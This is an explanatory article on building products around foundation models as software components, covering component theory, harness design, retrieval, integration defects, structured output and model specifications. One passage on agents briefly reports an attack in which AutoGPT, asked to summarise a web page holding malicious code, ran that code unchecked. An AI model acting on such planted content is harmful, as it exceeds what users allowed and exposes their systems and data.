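# Foundation models as software components: how AI systems are built on shared models and what engineering this demands

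## Foundation models, software components and the case for joining the two

A foundation model is a large AI model that an organisation trains once on broad data and many people then use for different purposes. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. OpenAI's GPT series is an example. Training a foundation model from scratch costs so much that most companies that want one in a product rent or download someone else's.

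Software components are a much older idea than foundation models. A component is a unit of software with a stated interface and stated dependencies, which others can build into their systems without knowing how it works inside. Database programs and mathematical libraries are examples. Since about 2023, some software engineers have proposed treating foundation models as components too, and managing them with the methods engineers already use for bought-in code.

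### How a model is made and used

A language model is a network of simple processing units joined by links, each with a number called a weight. Training adjusts these weights. Weber (2024) explains in *Large Language Models as Software Components* that training aims to make the network estimate how likely each possible next piece of a text is, with estimates that match real writing. The finished weights, which nobody writes by hand, determine how the model behaves. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion of them.

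The training data needs no human labelling. Google's BERT, an early foundation model, learned by filling in words blanked out of ordinary sentences. The missing words are the correct answers, so any text can be used this way, and a model provider (the organisation that trains a model and makes it available) can use far more data than people could label.

The two common ways to adapt a trained model to a particular task are prompting and fine-tuning. A prompt is the text sent to the model with each request, containing an instruction and perhaps a few worked examples. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Retraining every weight of a model the size of GPT-3 is extremely expensive, but cheaper methods adjust only a small set of parameters. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Foundation Model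 Based Systems*, report that LoRA, one such method, cuts the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000.

The product developer, the organisation that builds an application on the model, may never hold the model's weights. Its program can send prompts over an API, the interface through which one program makes requests of another, to a host that runs the model and charges for each request. Weber describes a small example from Honeycomb, whose tool for monitoring software is conventional except for one feature that uses a language model. Users once had to write their queries in a special form. Now they can type "which service has the highest latency?" and the tool passes the question to the model, which returns a query in Honeycomb's format for the user to run or correct.

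### The name and the prediction

The term "foundation model" dates from August 2021, when more than a hundred people, most of them at Stanford University, published a long survey, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They defined a foundation model as any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of further tasks. They rejected "language model" as too narrow, since the same approach works for images and much else, and "general-purpose model" because it hides the fact that the model is unfinished until somebody builds on it. They also called the model "only one component" of an AI system, though an increasingly important one.

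Bommasani and colleagues trace two ideas, emergence and homogenisation, through three periods. Emergence means that a system's behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Homogenisation means that builders of different systems converge on the same methods. With machine learning in the 1990s, programmers stopped spelling out how to do a task and let a general algorithm infer it from examples. With deep learning, from about 2010, systems also learned which features of the data matter, and one network design came to serve many applications. With foundation models, the ability to pick up a new task from a prompt also emerged, which GPT-3's makers had neither trained for nor expected, and builders began to share the model itself. An improvement or a defect in a shared model can therefore reach every product built on it.

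The claim that such models will underlie AI systems in general appears in two papers from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, which first circulated in 2023. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems*, reported a wide expectation that foundation models would be the "fundamental building blocks" of most future AI systems. Their companion taxonomy has nearly the same sentence, but with "many" instead of "most". They did not name the people who held this expectation or argue for it at length in either paper; they took it as the common view and moved on to questions of design. They roughly estimated that within five years a typical AI system would have one foundation model connecting many ordinary programs and a shrinking number of narrow models, and that the foundation model might later absorb much of the rest.

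In January 2024, Lu and colleagues wrote that most AI systems consisted of conventional models, each trained for one task, with no foundation model in the design. By 2026 this had changed a good deal. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a study of software that connects models to outside tools, notes that a growing number of systems in healthcare, finance and self-driving vehicles incorporate language models. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) examines 18 open-source projects built around a language model, which average more than 30,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. In *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, Dingler (2026) calls prompts a "load-bearing component of production software".

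Stars measure popularity among programmers, and a set of 18 well-known projects cannot show what share of all AI systems is built on foundation models, because those systems include many narrow models that attract no attention. The prediction is safe if worded with "many", but with "most" it is plausible for software that handles language and code and unproven for other software.

### What engineers mean by a component

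The idea goes back to a NATO conference at Garmisch, Germany, in October 1968, where Douglas McIlroy of Bell Telephone Laboratories complained that programmers starting on a compiler always asked what table mechanism to build, never which existing one to use. In his talk, printed as *Mass Produced Software Components* (1969), he called for an industry that would sell standard routines from a catalogue. For the sine function, for example, ten levels of precision, two ways of representing numbers, five ranges of input and three degrees of error checking make 300 routines. McIlroy wanted buyers to be able to order exactly the right one, without generality they don't need, treat it as a black box, and try a rival product later at modest cost.

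Four years later, David Parnas proposed a rule for dividing a program into modules. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a small indexing program. The first has a module for each processing step in the flowchart. In the second, each module hides one design decision from the others, such as how the program stores its lines of text, so a programmer who changes that decision has to rewrite only that module. Engineers call this information hiding, and it is why a component's user should not need to look inside.

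When a component hides its implementation, its callers must rely on the description of its interface. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains what that description should contain, using the example of a Paris courier. The customer must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pay 100 francs; the courier must then deliver it within four hours. A software contract likewise has a precondition, which states what the component may assume about its inputs, and a postcondition, which states what it guarantees in return. The contract also determines where a bug lies. It is in the caller if the precondition was broken, and in the component if the input was valid but the result is wrong.

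A 1996 workshop combined these ideas into the definition that the textbook chapter *What are Software Components?* calls the most widely adopted. Clemens Szyperski sets it out in *What a component is and is not*. A component is a part from which people assemble larger systems. It has "contractually specified interfaces and explicit context dependencies only", and its users can install it on its own. Third parties, meaning people with no access to the details of how the components were made, can combine it with other parts. Szyperski also requires that a component have no state that an outsider can observe, so that nobody can tell one copy from another. If copies could differ, two installations of the same component would behave differently and maintenance would become unmanageable.

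McIlroy's catalogue did not arrive in the form he wanted. In *Software Components*, Lampson (2004) judged that libraries of small parts had mostly failed, because a reusable part costs three to five times as much to build as a good module for one system, and because programmers who use it must spend so long learning how it really behaves. The successes were a few very large components: operating systems, browsers and databases. His verdict on small parts is now out of date, since programmers can download small open-source packages by the thousand, but his reasoning about large ones still holds.

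### The argument for treating models as components

The case rests on three premises, and the first is reuse. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study of what happens when many decision-makers share a model, argues that training consumes so many resources that it makes economic sense only if people reuse the model many times. Lampson's arithmetic about giant components supports the same point. A client who needs only 1% of a 20-million-line system would have to write 200,000 lines to do without it. Honeycomb similarly needs one narrow skill and uses an entire language model to get it. McIlroy hoped to spare buyers this unwanted generality, but they accept it when the general product is cheaper than a tailored one.

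Bommasani and colleagues observed that the labour can be divided, with one organisation gathering the data, another training the model and a third building the application. Szyperski says that the makers of components and the makers of their clients work "in mutual ignorance", so the contract is the common ground between them. A model provider and a product developer are in much the same position, because the provider cannot foresee every use and the developer cannot inspect how the model came by its behaviour. Bommasani and colleagues proposed that providers document their models as component makers do, with something like the data sheets that accompany metals and plastics.

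The last premise is that engineers already know how to manage components they did not build. They record which version they use, retest when it changes, and keep the component behind a thin layer of code so that they can replace it. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, lists version control and automated regression testing (checking that what worked before a change still works after it) among the methods to carry over to models. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes hosted models as core dependencies and proposes that product developers write contracts and use a gate to block updates that break them.

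If all three premises hold, it would be wasteful to invent a separate discipline for software that contains models. Ahmed Hassan and a group based mainly at Huawei have made the broadest attempt to adapt existing software engineering instead. In *Rethinking Software Engineering in the Foundation Model Era*, Hassan, Lin and colleagues (2024) coined the word FMware for software that uses foundation models as components, and listed ten engineering challenges that had made such software unproductive, costly and risky to develop. The list draws on customer projects. The paper then presents the group's own development platform, so the group has some interest in the problem being an engineering one.

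The third premise is the weakest, and much of the evidence against it comes from the advocates themselves. Hassan and colleagues write that most traditional practices and tools stopped applying when machine-learning models first entered software. Chishti and colleagues point out that the provider of a hosted model defines no specification of its behaviour for developers to test against, and propose that developers write one. Meyer's contract holds for every proper input, but Dingler settles for statistical contracts, such as one requiring at least 95% of outputs on a reference set to have the required format. These difficulties all arise because a foundation model's behaviour is emergent. A contract records what somebody meant a component to do, but nobody built the model's behaviour piece by piece to match such a record.

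The claim that a foundation model is a component in Szyperski's sense is factual and may well be false. The recommendation that engineers treat it as one can still hold when the model lacks some of a component's properties, because engineers can demand those properties from the provider or build them around the model. The recommendation fails only if nobody can supply them with reasonable effort.

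The advocates also define the component's boundaries differently. Weber uses "LLM component" for the part of an application that composes the prompt and handles the reply, so one product may contain several components around a single model. Dingler treats each call to a model as a component with its own typed interface. In both cases, the product developer builds part of the component and may be able to give it a property that the model alone lacks.

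### Six tests

The older literature yields six properties that a component's user should be able to rely on. Ordinary software has these properties only to some degree. Szyperski conceded that components at the time seldom came with even a full list of their requirements. The six properties serve as tests, first of the model as the provider supplies it and then of the model together with any code the developer has put around it.

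1. A stated interface. The provider declares in advance which inputs are acceptable and what the model guarantees about its outputs, precisely enough for an engineer to say, as with Meyer's courier, which side is at fault when something goes wrong.

2. Predictable combination. Someone who knows the parts only by their interfaces can work out how the assembled system will behave. Lampson warned that *n* components can have as many as *n*² interactions, and that ten parts from ten makers bring ten views of the world with them.

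3. Repeatable behaviour. The same request gets the same result, whichever copy answers it. This is Szyperski's rule about unobservable state, seen from the user's side.

4. Stable versions. A version name picks out one fixed behaviour, and the product developer decides when to move to the next. Lampson thought outside clients need a part to stay unchanged, or at least compatible, for years, and probably for as long as their own system lasts.

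5. Known contents. A black box excuses the user from studying how a part works, but not from knowing what it needs in order to run, which Szyperski's definition covers, or what went into it. For a model the ingredients include training data and sometimes earlier models, and a developer who cannot name them will struggle to trace a fault to its source.

6. Replaceability. The developer can take one model out, put another in and keep the rest of the product. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* credits standardised APIs with making such moves seamless. A shared message format does let a program send its requests to a different model, but to pass the test the product must still do its job with the replies.

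## How a model is built into a product

Engineers call the ordinary software around a model the "harness". It builds the prompts, stores the conversation history, runs tools and checks the replies. Product developers can use it to make up for what the model lacks.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an online shop has a support assistant, and a customer types, "My kettle arrived cracked. Can I still send it back?" *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 open-source applications and found that they generally handle a request in the same sequence of steps. The shop's assistant would follow that sequence, with extra steps for tools, checks and logs.

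The harness first converts whatever the customer sent into clean text. This is ordinary code, but developers often neglect it. If the customer attaches a scanned receipt, the code has to convert the image to text before a text-only model can use it. PDF-ChatBot, one of the applications in the study, skipped this conversion, so scanned documents reached the model as empty files. At this stage the harness can also remove personal details and reject questions unrelated to the shop.

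The next step is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The shop's returns policy was probably not in the model's training data, so the harness finds the relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. The model can then answer from those passages instead of relying on what it learned in training.

Retrieval needs some preparation. Before the assistant goes live, a program cuts the shop's documents into short chunks. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a semantic vector, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, and a vector database stores the results. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that lie close together. When the customer's question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector *q*, and the database returns the chunks whose vectors *d* are nearest. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

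similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Given a question about returns, the system uses this measure to find a few passages on that topic. Only the embedding is learned, and ordinary code splits the text into passages, stores them and searches them.

That code can go wrong in several ways. FastGPT cut documents after a set number of characters, even in the middle of a table. ChatDocs returned cooking recipes for a search about climate change, because both mention temperature. Shao and colleagues found imprecise retrieval in 45 of the 100 applications. Vasilevski, Rombaut and colleagues (2025) note in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Production-ready Trustworthy Foundation Model powered Software (FMware)* that vector search adds delay, and that a plain keyword search sometimes does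 as well with much less computing. Retrieving too many passages dilutes the answer, while retrieving too few may leave the model's errors uncorrected.

The harness then uses ordinary string handling to join the retrieved passages, the customer's question, the earlier conversation and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) into one long prompt. This prompt must fit into the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, which engineers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). An application called Quivr sent the entire conversation every time and passed a limit of 4,096 tokens after three or four exchanges. Of the 100 applications, 85 built prompts that exceeded the limit. Context windows have grown a great deal since then, so this failure should be rarer now.

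The harness then sends the model the prompt, along with settings such as the model's name, a cap on the length of the reply and a time limit, and gets text back. The developer is responsible for the settings. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) scanned 692 open-source projects for poor practice in this kind of code. In 55% of them, at least one call named a general model family instead of a fixed version, so the host could change the model without any change in the project's code. In 42%, some calls lacked limits such as those on time or length. The scanner read one file at a time and could miss settings made in other files, so the true figures may differ somewhat. In a sample checked by hand, 84 of the scanner's 97 alerts about versions were right.

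The model replies in text, but the rest of the program may need structured data. A developer can ask for JSON, a standard notation with named fields, which ordinary code can read. The finance module of an application called h2oGPT needed JSON, but the model sometimes used a different notation and the decoding failed. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues found that 44% of projects had code that accepted free text where a later step needed structured data.

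To answer the question about the kettle, the assistant may also need the delivery date. The model cannot look it up, but its reply can name a tool and the values to pass to it, such as an order lookup and an order number. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. If the model chooses several steps in a row this way, the system is an agent. The lookup is ordinary code, and so are the permissions that should limit it. Of 19 applications that could run system commands, 10 let one user's request reach another user's data. In one attack, AutoGPT had to summarise a web page that contained malicious code, and it ran the code without any check. The shop's harness should therefore take the customer's identity from the login and never from text that the model produces.

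The harness can check the draft answer before the customer sees it, and return an approved answer, a corrected one or a refusal. Ordinary code can confirm that the order number exists. Checking whether the answer agrees with the returns policy is harder and takes a person or another model. In their reference architecture, Lu and colleagues put such checks, which they call guardrails, on the user's prompt, each intermediate step and the final output.

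The harness logs the time, the prompt version, and the input and output of each part. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes why this matters, using the case of Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which a lead agent sends other agents to search for information. Users complained that it missed facts that were easy to find. The team could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, a poor choice of sources or failing tools until it added detailed logging.

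### Design choices and what they cost

Lu and colleagues list seven decisions for the designer of such a system. Three are how to divide work between the model and other software, whether the system should wait for a prompt or anticipate what the user wants, and how much of its intermediate work it should show. The other four affect cost most directly.

| Decision | Option | What it offers | What it costs |
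|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the model | Train your own | Full control over data and training | Very high spending on data, computing and staff |
| | Use an outside model unchanged | Much cheaper than training one | Limited room for context; accuracy problems remain |
| | Fine-tune an outside model | A better fit to the task | Labelled data and more training; the work does not carry over to another model |
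| Number of models | One very large model | Possibly better results, from training on many kinds of data together | Harder maintenance and few rival suppliers |
| | A chain of models | Easy replacement of one model in the chain | Time to learn the strengths and limits of each |
| Checking the reply | Automatic reply | Speed and low cost | Wrong or harmful answers can reach the user |
| | A verifier, human or AI | Fewer bad answers | Extra expense, and a model's reasoning is hard to check |
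| Number of agents | One | Simplicity; enough for common questions | Weaker results on complex tasks |
| | Several | One agent can plan while others do the tasks | Communication between agents and a more complex design |

The table doesn't include the time it takes to turn a good demonstration into a dependable product. Vasilevski and colleagues report that the last 20% of one such project at LinkedIn took four extra months.

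Lu and colleagues based their options on published work and their own projects, and did not count how often developers choose each one. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) counted this in *Measuring Agents in Production*, first released in December 2025. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 20 teams and the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

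Fourteen of the 20 teams used an off-the-shelf model and changed only the prompts. The paper's summary reports this as 70%, which is a share of the 20 teams, not of the 86 survey responses. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models, whose weights the provider does not release. The teams that chose the most powerful models said the cost was negligible compared with paying the doctors or engineers who would otherwise do the work. They avoided fine-tuning because it takes a lot of effort and they would have to repeat it when the provider replaced the underlying model.

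Teams varied more in how many models they used. Half combined several models. Some sent easy subtasks to a cheaper model, and some paired a language model with one for speech. A team might also keep an old model running alongside a new one because the new model could break prompts and workflows that developers had tuned to the old one. The table does not include this reason. In the survey, 59% of systems used more than one model, but only 22 people answered that question.

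Of the 31 people who described how they evaluated their systems, 74% relied on human judgement. Many systems could wait for a human check, since 66% of respondents to another question said a reply could take minutes or longer. In Lu and colleagues' chatbot, which helps scientists assess the risks of AI projects, an expert can review and edit what GPT-4 writes. A shop has less time because its customers are waiting, so it might answer policy questions automatically and have staff approve refunds.

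The teams also limited their agents' autonomy. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One system that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model determines how to do each task but not which task comes next. Among 60 surveyed systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Short runs give errors less chance to build up, but the agent does less of the work on its own.

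Other practitioners give similar advice. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 recorded conference talks and found that one approach was to start with as few agents as possible and add another only when it brings a measurable gain. Ge and colleagues cite guidance from Anthropic that goes further and recommends trying a single model call, with retrieval and examples, before building anything more complicated.

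This evidence comes from a selected group. Pan and colleagues found many of their participants through their own professional networks and looked for successful systems, so teams that gave up early are missing. Conference speakers choose what to tell an audience. Their talks date from September 2024 to September 2025, so they support the picture for 2025 but can't show what has changed since. The survey by Ge and colleagues covers research papers, not deployed systems. The ten-step figure will probably go out of date first, because it depends on how long a model can work reliably, and newer models have since replaced the ones the teams used, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3. The preference for buying a model over training one should last longer because it is based on cost.

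### What goes wrong when developers connect the parts

A product can fail even when each of its parts works. Shao and colleagues call a problem an integration failure only if developers could reduce it by changing how the parts interact, without retraining the model or patching someone else's library. They took the 100 applications as they stood on 22 May 2024, read more than 3,000 issue reports and found 320 confirmed defects. Searching every application for the same patterns then brought the total to 546 defects in 18 patterns. They found more than three types of defect in 77% of the applications. Many of the projects were small (half had about 67 GitHub stars or fewer), so the percentages may not hold for commercial products.

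One defect was in Webui, an application that answers questions from a collection of documents. Its database used each document's semantic vector as the document's identifier. When a user added a document, the code embedded only its topic labels, so two documents with the same labels got the same vector, and the second overwrote the first. If the shop's assistant had this defect, uploading a new page labelled "returns" could erase the existing policy. The assistant might then give a wrong answer, and staff would probably blame the model. The patch changes a few lines to embed each document's abstract along with its labels. Two documents with identical labels and abstracts would still get the same vector, so a separate identifier for each document would be safer.

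DB-GPT, a harder case, translates a request in ordinary language into SQL, the language of database queries, and sends the query to a database. If the query contains a syntax error, the database returns an error code. DB-GPT was supposed to repair the query or help the user do so, but it only displayed a general message that an application error had occurred. Shao and colleagues ran 1,534 test requests and found syntax errors in 24% of the queries, or roughly 370. Fixed rules, or a second attempt with the error message added to the prompt, could correct 26.9% of the faulty queries, or about 100. The other 270 or so may have needed a stronger model or a better description of the database, but good error handling would still have told the user what went wrong.

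Shao and colleagues write that simple code patches could resolve many of the 18 patterns, but do not say how many of the 546 defects this covers. The Webui example supports their view, but the DB-GPT example shows that a patch to the harness may remove only part of a problem.

Finding the right place to patch is difficult too. In *LIDL*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this and tested it on 146 defects, 128 of them from an enlarged version of Shao and colleagues' defect library. The tool maps the links between code, prompts and configuration files, then asks a language model whether correcting a given file would remove the symptom. With the best underlying model, the tool's top three suggestions included a correct file for 77% of the defects and a correct line for 50%. The best rival methods reached 64% and 41%.

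Repair was much less successful. When Tan and colleagues gave a model the bug report and the suspected files, its patches passed all the tests for only 17 of the 146 defects. The best rival methods repaired 13. Even if many patches are simple, as claimed, a short patch can still depend on knowing what the developer wanted. For example, when users of an application called evo.ninja asked "what can you do?", it ran a web search. The fault seemed to be in the code that selects an agent, but no existing line was wrong in the usual sense, and the fix was a new prompt for describing the system's abilities. In 13 of the 146 cases, the correction involved files that contain no program code, such as configuration files.

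Many of the bugs in these products have little to do with the model. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,268 forum posts and code samples about bugs in agents. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the largest groups were errors in program logic (22.6%), problems with libraries and APIs (18.8%) and wrong configuration (18.1%). Faulty prompts, failures to parse the model's output and requests that the chosen model could not perform together made up about 16% of the Stack Overflow sample and about 8% of the GitHub sample. These shares probably understate the bugs that involve the model, because developers are more likely to notice and ask about a crash than a plausible wrong answer. About 61% of the Stack Overflow bugs crashed the program.

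## What a model's interface promises and what it leaves open

A model's interface defines the form of the output much more precisely than its meaning. The interface has three layers: the form of the message a program sends, the form of the output it gets back, and the meaning of that output. A properly stated interface would include guarantees about all three.

The form of a message is easy to specify. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has some content and a role, such as developer, user or tool. The application sets the role, not the model. Ordinary code can check a request in this format and reject a malformed one, so a missing field is clearly the caller's fault.

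### How a program enforces the form of a reply

Constrained decoding prevents failures like the one in h2oGPT, whose model did not always reply in the JSON that the next step needed. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields of the record and the type of value each may hold. A model writes one token at a time, and before each token it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The decoding program works out which tokens could continue a valid record, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

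p′(*t*) = p(*t*) / *Z* if the schema allows token *t*, and 0 otherwise

Here *Z* is the total probability that the model had given to the allowed tokens.

Suppose the online shop's schema has a field called "refundable", which must be true or false. For this field, the model gives "true" a probability of 0.5, "false" 0.3 and "probably" 0.2. The program rules out "probably", so *Z* is 0.8, and the other two probabilities rise to 0.625 and 0.375. The record will now be valid, but if the customer has missed the deadline for returns, the right value is "false", and the model is more likely to write "true". Masking raised the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by the same factor, and it removed the only reply that a parser would have caught.

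The schema does not fully determine the output's form either, because the JSON Schema standard does not define where spaces and line breaks may go. Models are sensitive to these, so the same schema can produce different outputs in different decoding libraries, as *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) points out. In its tests, the accuracy of one model, Gemma, ranged from 73% with one library to 80% with another.

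### Whether a required format makes answers worse

Researchers have disagreed about this since 2024, when an early study found that models reasoned less well in JSON. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Ten models answered problems in mathematics, science and logic, either in free text or in a format such as JSON. All six open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) lost accuracy on average. The request in the prompt caused most of the loss, lowering accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for enforcement. Three of the four hosted models, all fairly recent, lost almost no accuracy or improved when the prompt asked for a format. One of the three, GPT-5.4 nano, did much worse when the host enforced a format other than JSON.

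*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proves that enforcement cannot make the correct answer less likely if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the schema allows that answer. Enforcement then divides the probability of the correct answer by the *Z* of each step leading to it. No *Z* is greater than 1, so the probability rises or stays the same, just as "false" rose from 0.3 to 0.375. In the paper's tests on open-weight models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from schemas that included some knowledge of the task, such as that an answer must have exactly four letters.

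The two results are compatible because the proof does not cover Lee and colleagues' single-pass tests. In those tests, the model had to reason inside the required format, so masking could change the reasoning as well as the answer. Nguyen and colleagues accept that masking could then either help or hurt. Other evidence is also mixed. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that small models suffer most, because producing the format takes up a larger share of their capacity. But in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), even a model with 405 billion parameters saw its first-attempt accuracy fall from 92.5% to 35.0% once the software enforced the format.

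Lee and colleagues found that developers can recover most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason in free text before it fills in the record. Using a separate call for the record nearly doubles the number of tokens. The model can instead switch to the required format at the end of a single reply, which added fewer than 15 tokens in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

### Valid records with wrong contents

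In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often the values in a record are right. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the reply with a human-checked answer. On 5,000 text records, the median model followed the schema 97.5% of the time, but the most accurate model, GLM-4.7, got only 83.0% of the values right. GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.97% of cases, but only 48.6% of its records were correct in every field. On meeting transcripts, the best model got only 23.7% of values right. In one transcript, the speakers gave a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, and a model wrote "25 to 35", an error that no schema check could catch.

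The scoring is strict. A model gets no credit for a value if it writes "United States" where the answer key has "American", or if it lists the right items in the wrong order. Giving credit for shared words raises GPT-5.4's score on text from 82.5% to 88.7%. Still, the gap between form and content is too wide for the scoring alone to explain. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning where they could, and their company's model was among the 21 tested. Newer models may well do better.

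In the main tests, the schema was included in the prompt but not enforced. Singh and colleagues also had the providers enforce it for three models on the meeting transcripts, and the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Enforcement did not guarantee valid records, and GPT-5.4's share of valid replies fell from 87% to 81%. One possible cause is the limit of 2,048 tokens per reply, since a record that is cut off is invalid even if every token in it follows the schema.

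Even a one-word reply can go wrong in this way. Jev, a hosted model from TypeSafe, returns only a probability for each option on a list that the developer supplies, so it cannot choose anything outside the list. Each option has a short name and a definition, such as "yes" for "A human should inspect this run". Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, swapped the definitions of "yes" and "no" and changed nothing else. A model that followed the definitions would now give the opposite name. On 32.5% of 1,200 questions, Jev instead gave the same name as before, which changed its decision. Laya, an open-weight model of the same type, did so on 76.9%. When the options were named 0 and 1, the figures were 2.1% and 6.5%.

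Developers wouldn't define "yes" as "no" in a real product, so these rates measure how strongly the names influence the model, not how often products fail. A smaller mismatch is more plausible. A shop might define "refundable" as "refundable in cash, not store credit", and the model might use the ordinary sense of the word. Sun and colleagues recommend neutral names, but their results suggest some caution. On questions with three to sixteen options, replacing the original names with letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%.

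### Why learned behaviour has no specification

An engineer cannot use a schema to check whether a value is true. That requires a specification, which states which outputs are correct for which inputs. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that learned components do not have one, and compare two systems to show why.

A tax program might have one part that works out income, another that works out deductions and a third that writes the tax return. The tax rules determine what each part must produce, so a return is either right or wrong. A wrong result for even one valid input means there is a bug, and nobody would accept a program that got only 98% of users' returns right. Checking each part's output against its own input shows where the bug is.

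The other system writes captions for photographs. A caption such as "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building" may be good or poor, but no rule settles whether it is correct, and human judges can disagree. Developers use machine learning here because they cannot write such a rule. They train the model on examples of good captions and then judge it by its fit, meaning how well it serves its purpose on a representative set of examples. The score that counts as good depends on the problem, so 30% may be good for a hard problem and 99% only acceptable for another.

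The claim that nobody can define a correct output is weaker for foundation models than for the captioning system, because product developers give foundation models many tasks that have definite answers. For example, the shop's policy and the delivery date determine whether a customer can return a kettle. But Kästner and colleagues also argue that nobody expects a learned model to be right for every input, even where right and wrong are clear. This second claim holds for foundation models, and it undermines Meyer's way of assigning blame. If the provider offered only a model that is usually right, one wrong answer about a kettle does not break any promise.

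Kästner and colleagues point out that ordinary software almost never has the strong formal specifications found in textbooks. Its documentation is mostly informal, covers only some of the behaviour, and may not exist at all. But unlike with a model, engineers could in principle write the specification when a dispute arises and use it to decide which part is at fault. Models do have some specification, since developers know what a model is for and can sometimes state firm requirements, such as a rule about fairness. Models and ordinary software therefore differ in degree, though the difference is large.

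### Prompts and published rules as partial specifications

The developer's prompt supplies some of what is missing by stating what the product needs, but it leaves a great deal out because the developer expects the model to fill the gaps with common sense. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well that works in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They drew up 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products for sale. Each prompt stated only some of its task's requirements.

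In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on format (70.7%) and worst on requirements that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather. A returns policy consists largely of such conditional rules. Compliance with unstated requirements was also about twice as likely to drop sharply with a new version of the model as compliance with stated ones.

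Stating every requirement in the prompt does not fully solve the problem, because the models missed more requirements when the list was long. They met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt contained only one, but with 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0%, missing almost three per reply. Yang and colleagues got better results with a search program that chose which requirements to state. It shortened the prompts by more than 40% and raised accuracy by 3.8% on average, partly by dropping requirements that the model met anyway. Because unstated requirements are more likely to fail after a model update, Yang and colleagues advise developers to keep testing the full list. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists.

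Providers also publish rules for their models' behaviour. The *Model Spec* ranks instructions by source, so that OpenAI's rules override the developer's instructions, which override the user's. Some of its rules are precise enough to test. If a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, the correct reply is one haiku. Published rules like this help developers tell bugs from intended behaviour.

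But the Model Spec does not guarantee how a model will behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation", and describes it as a target rather than a claim about how models already behave. Training may lag behind the text, may accidentally teach something contrary to it, and can never cover every situation. A model may also learn the right behaviour for the wrong reason and then fail in a new situation. OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured the gap between the text and model behaviour with 596 test prompts. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The prompts were everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, so its small lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is somewhat doubtful.

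Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a similar document for the company's general-access models. It says that some specialised models do not fully fit it, and warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". A product developer can use either document to learn what the provider intends, but still has to measure what the model does.

### Contracts on probabilities

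A model that isn't guaranteed to be right might still report how likely it is to be right. A developer could then use its answer when that probability is high and refer other cases to a person. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) sets out what a program should be able to rely on when it uses such numbers. The contract specifies the event, the evidence available and how to read the output as a probability. It also lists relations that must hold between answers, for instance that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one, and that two ways of asking about the same event give the same number.

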